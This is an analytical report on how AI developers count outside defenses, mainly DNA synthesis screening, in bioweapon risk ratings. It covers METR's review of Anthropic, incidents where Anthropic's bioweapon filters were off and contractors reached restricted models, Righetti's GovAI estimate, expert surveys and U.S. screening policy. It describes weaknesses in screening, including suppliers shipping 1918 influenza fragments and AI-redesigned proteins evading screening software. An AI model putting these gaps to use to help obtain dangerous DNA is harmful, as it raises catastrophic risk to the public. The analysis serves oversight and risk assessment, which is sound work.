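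Most of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's independent research ability had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that someone who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%.

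METR had other objections to the survey. Anthropic asked the five employees who first gave higher answers to clarify them, but nobody questioned those who gave reassuring answers, which could bias the results toward reassurance. One of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and in one table Anthropic asked them about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because such judgments had proved unreliable in its earlier experiments with software developers.

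Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields because it assumed models would automate that research first. METR thought this was likely but wanted evidence. It also argued that AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing every researcher, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

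METR could do this because it had spent years measuring AI models and had its own figures to compare with the company's. It had no comparable experience or data on outside defenses. It said it lacked expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and it did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic had argued that DNA suppliers would stop most attackers, METR could have criticized the reasoning but could not have supplied better evidence.

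The absence of bad news would also be weaker evidence about defenses. If a model could automate a whole field of research, someone would probably notice within months, but biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that a defense works. In the invented chain, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is about 99.2% if screening and public health work as the developer believes, and about 98% if neither works at all.

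METR's independence had limits as well. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although it let METR say publicly that a review was under way and requested no redactions. METR wants companies' rights in future reviews limited to removing sensitive information. The work covered one section of one report and took more than seven weeks from the first unpublished documents to the finished versions. A reviewer who had to arrange test orders at DNA companies would need longer than the 30 days in Anthropic's policy.

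### What a developer's own reports can miss

The alternative is to trust developers to report their own problems, and Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a serious one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block biological weapons content did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the disclosure in detail, and thezvi's account agrees on the main figures.

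A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations would have seen anything unusual. To investigate, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in that period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate tests of the model's defenses. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

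This finding depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 identified dangerous conversations, since staff read only a small share of the conversations it marked and apparently relied on its judgment for the rest. But Anthropic concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

The case partly supports self-reporting, since Anthropic published embarrassing details and corrected its rating of the February 2026 risk from "very low" to "low". But the February report had come out while the filters were still off, and Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. An outside reviewer who read only that report could hardly have found the problem, because it contained no sign of it. To find it, someone would have had to send a harmless test request through each route into the model and check that the filter blocked it.

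A company that can overlook the failure of its own filter for eleven months is unlikely to notice quickly when a DNA supplier stops screening. The lapse is also a reason to apply the same rules of confirmation and expiry to developers' own safeguards, which they now credit largely on their own evidence. While the filters were off, outside defenses were part of what could have kept a malicious contractor from getting a weapon. A rating that left them out would have exaggerated the danger during those months, but one that counted them without confirmation would have been no better supported than the February report.

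Anthropic had also relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors. It said many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning attackers with only basic technical training. The vendors worked under contract, so their vetting was not strictly an outside defense, but it was a protection run by others that Anthropic had not confirmed, and it turned out to be weak.

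In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic to a second incident on the same platforms, and the company confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key giving them access to models beyond their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among its most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A developer that counted an outside defense in its risk rating would need a similar way for suppliers, their employees or customers to report that the defense had failed.

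Anthropic also gave its Mythos 5 model broad access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or omitted anything. In 24 minutes, the model judged the section it reviewed largely faithful, but it found one part too reassuring and objected that an informative incident had been removed entirely. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. However, Anthropic had trained the model and set its task, and the model could examine nothing outside the company.

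Reviewers' methods can go out of date too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. When credit for DNA screening expires, the model should therefore also undergo new tests, since a stronger model may get past screening that an older one could not.

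### Would auditors look at outside defenses?

Legal duties could replace voluntary review, but existing duties mostly concern the developer. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office safety frameworks that meet set criteria. They are also expected, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test their most capable models. The evaluators would examine what a model can do and might question an assumption about screening, but they would have no particular reason to visit a DNA supplier.

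California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues report, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear. The state can't enforce a promise about outside defenses that a company never made, but if a company wrote into its framework that credit for DNA screening lapses after twelve months without a new test, the state might be able to enforce that. The risk of a fine could also discourage companies from writing such a clause.

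The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls could check whether a company had followed its own procedure for counting society's defenses, if it had one, but would learn little about the defenses themselves from the company's records.

Anthropic already commissions a narrower audit. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether the results were good. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had disclosed its reliance on DNA screening even if the screening no longer worked.

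Internal checks are weaker still at most companies. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic was the only one to document such a role in detail. These scores measure what companies had promised in writing by 2025, so actual practice may be better or worse.

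Lawmakers could extend an audit duty to outside defenses by requiring auditors to list every defense that lowered a rating, the organization that had confirmed it and the date of the last test. Auditors would not need expertise in biology or software to do this. A defense would get no credit if the developer could not name an organization that had confirmed it.

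## Whether a rating already includes the defense

Before a developer lowers its risk estimate to account for DNA screening, it has to know whether the estimate already assumes that suppliers screen their orders. If so, lowering it counts the same protection twice. A developer can also give screening too much credit when its model helps attackers evade screening, or when several competitors rely on the same screening to justify their own releases.

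### Screening hidden in another factor

In the invented chain, attackers succeed in production with probability 0.2 and get their materials with probability 0.5, which gives a yearly risk of 0.8%. Suppose the developer got the production figure by asking biologists how often a novice would manage to make the agent, and the biologists allowed for suppliers turning some orders away. If the developer had told them to assume that every order arrives, they would have said 0.4 instead of 0.2. The table does not change the attempt rate or the public health factor.

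| Calculation (invented figures) | Production | Materials | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0.4 | 1 | 3.2% |
| Screening counted once | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Screening counted twice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8% |

The developer reports 0.8% when the true figure is 1.6%. Publishing a stand-alone rating as well would not expose the mistake. The developer would set the materials factor to 1 and report the risk without screening as 1.6%, when it is really 3.2%. Both published figures would be half the true values, so the ratio between them would still look right.

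The developer could also make the opposite mistake. If the biologists had assumed that every order arrives, but the developer believed they had allowed for refusals, it would leave out the deduction and report 1.6% instead of the correct 0.8%. That could needlessly keep a useful model off the market.

A developer can avoid both mistakes by asking how often a novice who already has all the materials would succeed, and asking separately about getting the materials. It could also ask the same people the production question twice, once with screening and once without. If their answers differed, the developer would know they had been counting screening as part of production.

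### GovAI's way of turning test results into risk

Real estimates contain the same ambiguity. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, Righetti (2025) set out to convert capability test results into a yearly risk. He considered only attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organization, and who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

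Righetti multiplies six factors. Four of them describe the attackers, whom he groups by education. The arrows in the table show how the figures change if AI systems become able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack.

| Factor | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
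| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past real-world obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The other two factors are the same for everyone. A release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

For the PhDs without AI help, 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 gives about 20,000 capable people, and at 0.3 attacks per million people a year, they carry out about 0.006 attacks a year. Adding the other two groups and multiplying by 20% gives a yearly risk of about 0.16%, or 1.1% with AI coaching. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation gives 0.15% and 1.05%. The ranges are wide, and with AI coaching his 90% interval runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments)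 reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

Righetti labels the 1.05% "pre-mitigation", meaning before any new measures. The figure already accounts for existing screening, because the obstacles in the third factor include getting DNA orders past the companies that screen them, along with setting up a working laboratory, avoiding the police and spreading the virus. He considered the DNA step the hardest of the four, though he thought screening was limited because the law did not require it and some companies did none. A developer that started from 1.05% and took off half for screening would count the existing voluntary screening twice.

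One of Righetti's rough checks on the third factor suggests how much credit it contains. He assumes attackers fail at each of the four obstacles 30% of the time, so 24% (0.7⁴) get past all four. Without the DNA obstacle, 34% (0.7³) would succeed. On that crude basis, a stand-alone version of his 1.05% would be about 1.5%.

The estimate also accounts for public health measures. The 20% chance of an epidemic comes from three guesses: a 40% chance that some known virus could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads despite measures such as quarantine. (The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up.) He bases the death toll on natural epidemics, and doctors and health agencies had already reduced deaths in many of those. A developer that lowered the estimate to account for hospitals or vaccines would again need to find out how much of their effect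 it already includes.

Righetti also reports the third factor inconsistently, so anyone borrowing it should check which version they have. For science graduates, he uses 26% in most of his tables and 33% in his summary table, while his text says he adjusted the figure to 50%. Some tables describe the factor as the share of attackers "caught or stopped", but he uses it in the multiplication as the share who get through. The gap between 26% and 50% is about as large as the whole credit for screening in the invented chain.

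### What a baseline year leaves open

Policies that compare a model with the tools of an earlier year raise a similar question. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons specifies which AI models to compare against, but not which defenses to assume. The comparison could be with the world as it was in 2023, including that year's screening, or with today's world without the newer models.

The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose screening stopped 30% of attempts to get materials in 2023 and stops 50% now, and a new model raises the chance that production succeeds from 5% to 20%. The yearly risk with the model is 0.8%. In 2023 it was 0.28%, so the model seems to add 0.52 percentage points. With 2023 models and today's screening, the risk would be 0.2%, so the model really adds 0.6 points.

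The error grows as defenses improve. If screening now stopped 90% of attempts, the risk with the new model would be 0.16%, below the 0.28% of 2023. The model would seem to have made the world safer, even though it would have quadrupled today's risk from 0.04%. A developer that wants to know what its model adds should therefore keep the old AI models in the comparison and use present defenses on both sides.

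If a risk estimate assumes the defenses of a fixed year, later deducting the full effect of current defenses counts the earlier ones twice. A developer updating an estimate that assumed 2023's screening should deduct only the improvement since then. If screening let through 70% of attempts in 2023 and lets through 50% now, the estimate should fall by 29%, rather than by the full 50% that screening now stops.

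Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons probably avoids some of this because it concerns whether a model can replace a leading specialist. It lists designing, testing, formulating and spreading an agent, but not getting the materials. That omission doesn't affect the comparison if the materials are as hard to get with the specialist's help as with the model's. But a specialist may make them easier to get. Righetti gives biology PhDs a better chance of getting past screening, partly because they can offer more plausible reasons for their orders. A model could supply a specialist's knowledge without the professional standing that reassures a supplier, and the threshold would then overstate how well the model replaces the specialist.

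Anthropic's lower threshold, for known weapons, covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. How much a model helps someone obtain a weapon depends on what suppliers check, but Anthropic doesn't specify a year or a level of screening in this threshold.

The baseline year also determines how much AI help a developer counts as already available. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that three models from 2024, including OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, could already guide a motivated user. In their test conversations, the models gave accurate instructions for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. If they are right, a new model that offered the same help would seem to add nothing when compared with a 2024 baseline. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 and Anthropic's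 of 2023 both avoid this problem. But the conversations don't show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory, and they concern DNA that someone has already bought, so they don't show whether screening would have stopped the order.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated

Few studies have asked experts directly how much mandatory screening would reduce the risk from AI. One that did is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

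The panel first gave an unconditional estimate, then considered 13 scenarios in which large language models had gained some dangerous ability. In one, a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. In another, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The panel then revised its estimates, assuming that AI companies kept their most capable models closed and made their safeguards harder to get around, and that major economies legally required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders.

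| What the panel assumed | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening | 0.4% |

The panel was forecasting the real world of 2028, so its answers in the first three rows already allowed for some outside defense, unless its members thought suppliers would stop their voluntary screening. The last row therefore shows the effect of a legal screening requirement, along with better AI safeguards, compared with whatever screening the panel expected otherwise.

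These figures don't isolate the effect of screening, because the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% reflects both countermeasures. That drop leaves 32% of the risk. If the effects multiply, screening might cut the risk by 20% and safeguards by 60%, since 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The figures fit equally well if those percentages are swapped, or if each countermeasure cuts the risk by about 43%. Screening could account for anywhere from none of the 68% reduction to all of it. That range is approximate, because the median expert for one question may not be the median expert for the other.

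A developer that overlooked this could count its own safeguards twice. Suppose it cited the study as evidence that screening cuts the risk by 68%, then multiplied by 0.4 because it believed its filters stop 60% of misuse. It would report a risk of 1.25% × 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.16%, less than half the 0.4% that the median expert expected with both protections in place.

One question in the survey did concern the acquisition step. Righetti, who drew on the survey, reports that the median expert gave a science graduate a 10% chance of obtaining the DNA for the 1918 influenza virus if screening was not mandatory. Many experts put the chance far higher, and some cited private tests of suppliers. The 10% doesn't isolate the effect of screening, because a graduate might fail for other reasons, such as ordering the wrong thing.

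Applying the panel's reduction to Righetti's estimates would also be a mistake, because they cover different events. He counted epidemics that killed as few as 10,000 people, but only if small groups caused them. The panel considered larger epidemics caused by anyone, including states, and screening might do much less against a state laboratory than against a graduate working alone.

Most of the panel's members expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A developer that used 0.3% as the current risk would therefore be ignoring the panel's own judgment about how such a model would change the risk, though some members might have revised that judgment after learning how soon AI had matched the team.

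A later survey suggests another way to count defenses twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* followed a randomized trial of whether access to large language models helps people with laboratory work. Forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. In a simple chain, a fivefold rise in the production factor would multiply the risk by five. The forecasters may have doubted that trial results carry over to real attacks, or thought that most of the danger comes from experts who need less help. They may also have considered obstacles outside the laboratory, such as DNA screening. If so, a developer that used their doubling and then lowered its risk estimate for screening would count screening twice.

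### When the defense and the attacker's skill are linked

A developer may state its baseline correctly and still give a defense too much credit, because the defense can work less well against the attackers whose risk is being rated. In the earlier example of a model that helps attackers get orders past screening, the true risk was 1.44%, but a developer relying on older tests of the screening would report 0.8%. The example is plausible because the think tank CSIS, in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, expects list-based screening to miss future threats that involve AI.

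The same error can occur without any help from AI. Suppose only one attacker in five will ever have the skill to make the agent. The skilled attackers get their orders past screening 90% of the time, and the others 40%. Someone who tested suppliers with orders from a typical mix of attackers would correctly find that screening stops half of the orders (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 get through). But only the skilled attackers could have used the DNA, and screening stops one in ten of their orders. The risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8, which is again 1.44%.

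Several of Righetti's reviewers pointed out that people who master the laboratory work are probably more capable or more determined than average, so they should also do better against the other obstacles. He therefore estimated the chance of getting past those obstacles only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory. He treated the survey's 10% as too low for them because it referred to any science graduate.

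AI coaching helps with the obstacles, which should raise the share of people who get past them. But it also brings many more ordinary people through the laboratory stage, and they are less resourceful than the few who would have managed alone. Righetti assumes that the two effects roughly cancel and leaves the factor at 26%. This assumption is reasonable but untested. If the share instead rose by half, to 39%, for everyone except the PhDs, his rounded figures would give a yearly risk of about 1.6% rather than 1.1%.

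The test he proposes for dangerous planning ability would not settle the matter. Science graduates would spend two weeks writing an attack plan with AI's help, and judges chosen by the American national security community would grade it. An average of 7 out of 9 would cross his threshold. Teams that had only the internet averaged 3.5 in a 2023 study. The judges would consider how the plan proposes to obtain DNA, but nobody would find out whether a supplier would fill the order.

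Links between factors can also lower an estimate. In Righetti's estimate, AI coaching raises the number of people who could make and release a virus elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but raises the risk only sevenfold. Most of the added people are graduates and others, whom he considers much less likely than PhDs to attempt an attack. Multiplying the old risk by eleven would therefore overstate the new risk.

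### One defense, several developers

The remaining error can occur even if every developer rates its own model correctly. Suppose five developers each have a model like the one in the invented chain, and each follows a policy that allows release only if the yearly risk is below 1%. Without credit for screening, each developer rates its model at 1.6% and holds it back. Credit for screening lowers each rating to 0.8%, so all five release their models.

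If each model draws its own attackers, the total risk is 5 × 0.8%, or 4% a year, which is four times the limit that each developer stayed within. If the same people would have attacked with whichever model they had, the total is closer to 0.8%, because a second equally helpful model gives them little extra help.

The total probably lies in between, but it stays under 1% only if the attackers overlap almost completely. If half of each model's attackers are common to all five models, the total is 0.4% for the shared group plus 5 × 0.4% for the rest, or 2.4%. Even if 90% are shared, the total is 1.12%.

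Righetti's method suggests a large overlap between the attackers that different models would help. He starts with a fixed number of people who have the means and the education, and AI makes more of them capable. A second model of the same ability would mostly help the same people as the first. But he also assumes that more graduates would try if they knew AI improved their chances, and five heavily publicized models might attract more of them than one. Attackers whom several models could help would tend to choose the one with the weakest safeguards, so the risk would be closer to that model's figure than to the average.

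Refusing to give credit would not solve the problem. Five developers whose stand-alone ratings were 0.9% would all release their models, and with separate attackers the total risk would be 2.25% even after screening stopped half the attempts. The problem comes from applying a limit to one model at a time, and credit makes it worse by letting more models under the limit. It would remain even if all five developers had paid equally for the screening, so it is separate from free-riding.

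A 1% limit on the industry's total risk would deal with this directly. If different attackers used each of the five models, each model's equal share would be only 0.2 percentage points, so a model at 0.8% would need much stronger safeguards. If the same attackers used all five, every model could stay at 0.8%.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* already describes risk in roughly these terms. It defines "absolute" risk as the risk across the industry if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. In the example, a company using this definition would have to report between 0.8% and 4%, depending on how much it thought the attackers overlapped. Anthropic's overall rating for known chemical and biological weapons, "very low but not negligible", doesn't show how much overlap the company assumed.

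## DNA synthesis screening: how much is covered and how well it works

A developer that has avoided double-counting still needs to know what share of dangerous orders DNA screening stops. Published sources include rough estimates of how many suppliers screen and a few tests of whether they catch dangerous orders, but almost nothing about what suppliers do after catching one.

### What a supplier checks

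Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes the usual procedure at suppliers that screen in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

A match doesn't prove that an order is dangerous, because a pathogen's genome also contains "housekeeping" genes, which do routine work and don't make the organism harmful. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) explained that a highly trained person has to judge ambiguous orders, and that these orders account for most of what suppliers spend on checking sequences.

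How much protection screening gives therefore depends on three separate numbers:

- Coverage, in this context, is the share of orders that go to a supplier that screens.
- The detection rate is the share of dangerous orders that those suppliers flag.
- The follow-up rate is the share of flagged dangerous orders that they then refuse.

In a hypothetical case with 80% coverage, 90% detection and 75% follow-up, screening stops 54% of dangerous orders (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75). Quoting the 80% as the effect of screening would overstate it by almost half. Of the three rates, only coverage has a widely quoted estimate for real suppliers.

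Following up on flagged orders is hard because malicious orders are so rare. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them malicious, and the software flags 90% of the malicious orders and 1% of the rest. Staff would then have to find nine malicious orders among about 10,000 flagged ones. Even with excellent software, a company could ship dangerous DNA if a tired reviewer accepts a plausible explanation.

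A refusal also does little if the customer can try another supplier. With the invented 54% chance of being stopped, an attacker gets the material on the first attempt 46% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of success rises to 71% after two attempts and 84% after three. Reporting the refused order to the police might end the attempts. In 2017, as DiEuliis and colleagues noted, American suppliers could report suspicious orders to the FBI, but many countries had no authority to receive such reports.

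### Where the 80% comes from

Most estimates of coverage start from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of suppliers that have agreed to screen. Five large suppliers founded it in 2009, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Writers often say that IGSC members hold 80% of the market.

The figure was in print by August 2017, when DiEuliis and colleagues wrote that the IGSC had 11 members "representing 80% of the market". They gave no source or counting method, so readers can't tell who measured the share, when, or whether it refers to revenue, orders or the amount of DNA. The membership was also changing, as BGI in China and Bioneer in Korea had joined within the previous two years.

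The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reasoned on an undated page that because IGSC members have an estimated 80% of the global market, "approximately one in five orders likely goes unscreened". *Competitive Compliance*, published in February 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites unnamed experts' estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. The match is weak confirmation, since ARI's figure may repeat NTI's.

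NTI's inference works only if IGSC members' share of orders equals their share of the market, every member screens every order, and no other company screens. All three assumptions are doubtful. Suppose the 80% refers to revenue, and an average order costs $400 at a member and $100 elsewhere. For every $1,000 customers spend, members and other companies would each fill two orders, so members would handle only half of the orders. But some companies outside the IGSC do screen, which would raise coverage.

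The 80% also leaves out much of the DNA that people make. In 2017, IGSC members screened orders for double-stranded DNA longer than 200 base pairs, but they did not routinely screen short single-stranded DNA, which laboratories order in far greater quantities. The market share also excludes DNA that a laboratory makes for itself on a benchtop synthesizer, since there is no order for a supplier to screen. In *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity* (2015), Carter and Robert Friedman expected these machines to move some of the market in-house.

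The figure also doesn't describe the companies that make up the other 20%. IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, has mapped more than 700 companies in 81 countries that provide synthetic DNA or RNA, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines. If a few large companies dominate the market, the remainder could be spread over hundreds of small ones. An attacker willing to look around would then find many suppliers that might not screen orders, even though scientists, who mostly buy from the large companies, would see an industry that screens nearly everything.

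IBBIS also reports that more than 500 of these companies would need to screen to be sure of complying with local policy, such as export controls and pathogen licences. This suggests that many of those that don't screen are taking a legal risk, but it doesn't show how many do screen.

DiEuliis and colleagues wrote that it was unknown how many orders suppliers flagged, how many they referred to the authorities, and whether checking customers accomplished much of what checking sequences did. They also called for studies of the companies that don't screen and of whether screening deters anyone. An AI developer would need this information because it describes detection and follow-up, which market share does not.

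Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, lists four targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026). Two are numerical, one for how many companies screen and one for how well screening works. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

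This 80% is a share of companies, so it isn't comparable with the IGSC's 80%, which is a share of the market. If the 90% applies only to the companies that screen, the industry could meet both numerical targets with 72% of companies screening well (0.8 × 0.9), leaving more than a quarter of companies open to an attacker. Neither target covers follow-up after a company identifies a dangerous sequence.

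### What test orders can show

A simple way to test screening is to order DNA that suppliers ought to refuse. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London apartment. EBRC credits the episode with drawing considerable attention to screening, and the IGSC formed three years later. One order to one supplier proves that a gap existed, but not how common such gaps were.

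In a 2024 exercise at MIT, researchers asked suppliers for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and most of the suppliers shipped them. This is strong evidence that 80% coverage doesn't provide 80% protection. The 1918 virus is among the best-known pathogens, so suppliers didn't need advanced software to recognize it.

The exercise still doesn't give a detection rate. A supplier might ship a dangerous fragment because it doesn't screen, its software misses the sequence, or the customer looks legitimate. A law could address the first failure, better software the second, and better follow-up the third. The result also counts suppliers equally, whatever their size, and some may have improved their procedures since.

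The number of test orders also matters, so for each result the table gives a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate, assuming the orders were independent.

| Invented test | Orders caught | Plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 orders | 9 | 55% to almost 100% |
| 20 orders | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 200 orders | 180 | 85% to 94% |

Suppliers catch 90% of the orders in all three tests, but a cautious developer could assume a detection rate of 55% after the smallest test and 85% after the largest. The 85% figure is justified only if the 200 orders in the largest test are independent. If 20 suppliers all used the same screening software, testing all 20 would reveal little more about detection than testing one, although it would still reveal differences in follow-up.

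The U.S. government plans to test both screening tools and suppliers regularly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will run the tests under a policy issued in November 2026, and they could produce the first official detection rate. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) had recommended a narrower approach on behalf of EBRC, in which third parties would assess basic sequence screening and the government would describe the process for checking customers and following up on flagged orders.

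Monrad and colleagues want policies to preserve "strategic ambiguity", so that someone with bad intentions can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Publishing the results could undermine that, but outsiders need to see the evidence to judge an AI developer's claim of credit for screening. As a compromise, NIST could publish the overall detection rate and give each supplier's results only to that supplier and to reviewers who have agreed to confidentiality.

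### AI design tools and the software that screens

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins. Gammack warns that this becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while preserving a dangerous function. Suppliers can't treat an unfamiliar sequence as a sign of danger, because scientists use the same AI tools to develop drugs and agricultural products and will place a growing number of legitimate orders for DNA unlike anything in nature.

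A Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested this weakness by using AI to design variants of dangerous proteins. Screening software could miss these variants, and developers then repaired the software. Defenders can therefore respond once someone has found a problem, but the repaired software may still miss variants made with later design tools. The study tested only software, so it is evidence about detection and not about coverage or follow-up.

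The average detection rate can fall even if the software and suppliers stay the same, because more attackers may use redesigned sequences. Suppose software catches 90% of natural dangerous sequences and 40% of redesigned ones. If one attacker in five uses redesigned sequences, the software catches 80% of attempts. If half of them do, it catches 65%. A developer that cited a test from the earlier period would claim too much credit for screening, even though the test's figures were correct.

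The design tool may come from someone other than the developer whose rating depends on screening. A company might show that its chatbot can't redesign proteins, while a university releases a specialized tool that can. Attackers could then use the chatbot for laboratory advice and the university's tool for the design. The company's model would be no more capable than before, but the screening its rating relied on would be weaker.

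Regulators have tried to move from screening sequences by resemblance to screening them by function, or what a sequence does. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on October 2 that a function-based U.S. standard would apply from October 13 and that the promised guidance on how to meet it had not appeared. The government replaced the whole framework 23 days after that date.

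Function is also harder to judge, because a biologist may not know what an unfamiliar sequence does. DiEuliis and colleagues listed sequences of unknown function among the causes of ambiguous flags. Stricter software would catch more dangerous orders but also send more harmless ones to human reviewers. In the example of a million orders, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% would triple the reviewers' work. They might then become less careful, so better detection can lower the follow-up rate.

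### The new U.S. policy

Chemists made poliovirus from scratch in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening practice since then as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. The health department's 2010 guidance was voluntary. In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal money for life sciences research (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Funded researchers had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, but the suppliers attested to this themselves and chose their own screening tools.

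In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The government will phase it in and apply it fully from October 2027.

Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA strand) with a tool that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening tools' operators will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, so the government should eventually know how many orders are flagged.

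The policy goes further on benchtop synthesizers than the 2024 framework, which covered only their sale. A new machine may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This partly closes a gap in the IGSC figure. But the requirement covers only new machines, and many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer to buy these back or exchange them, but does not require it.

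A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties are much stronger than anything in the voluntary system, but they apply only to people who take federal money. NTI points out that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

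This limit matters more for a catastrophic risk rating than for ordinary compliance. Suppose that 80 of every 100 orders already go to suppliers that screen, and that federally funded laboratories place 10 of the other 20. If the policy moves those 10 orders to certified suppliers, coverage rises from 80% to 90%. But an attacker with no federal grant can still use every supplier that was available before, so the policy adds no protection against this attacker.

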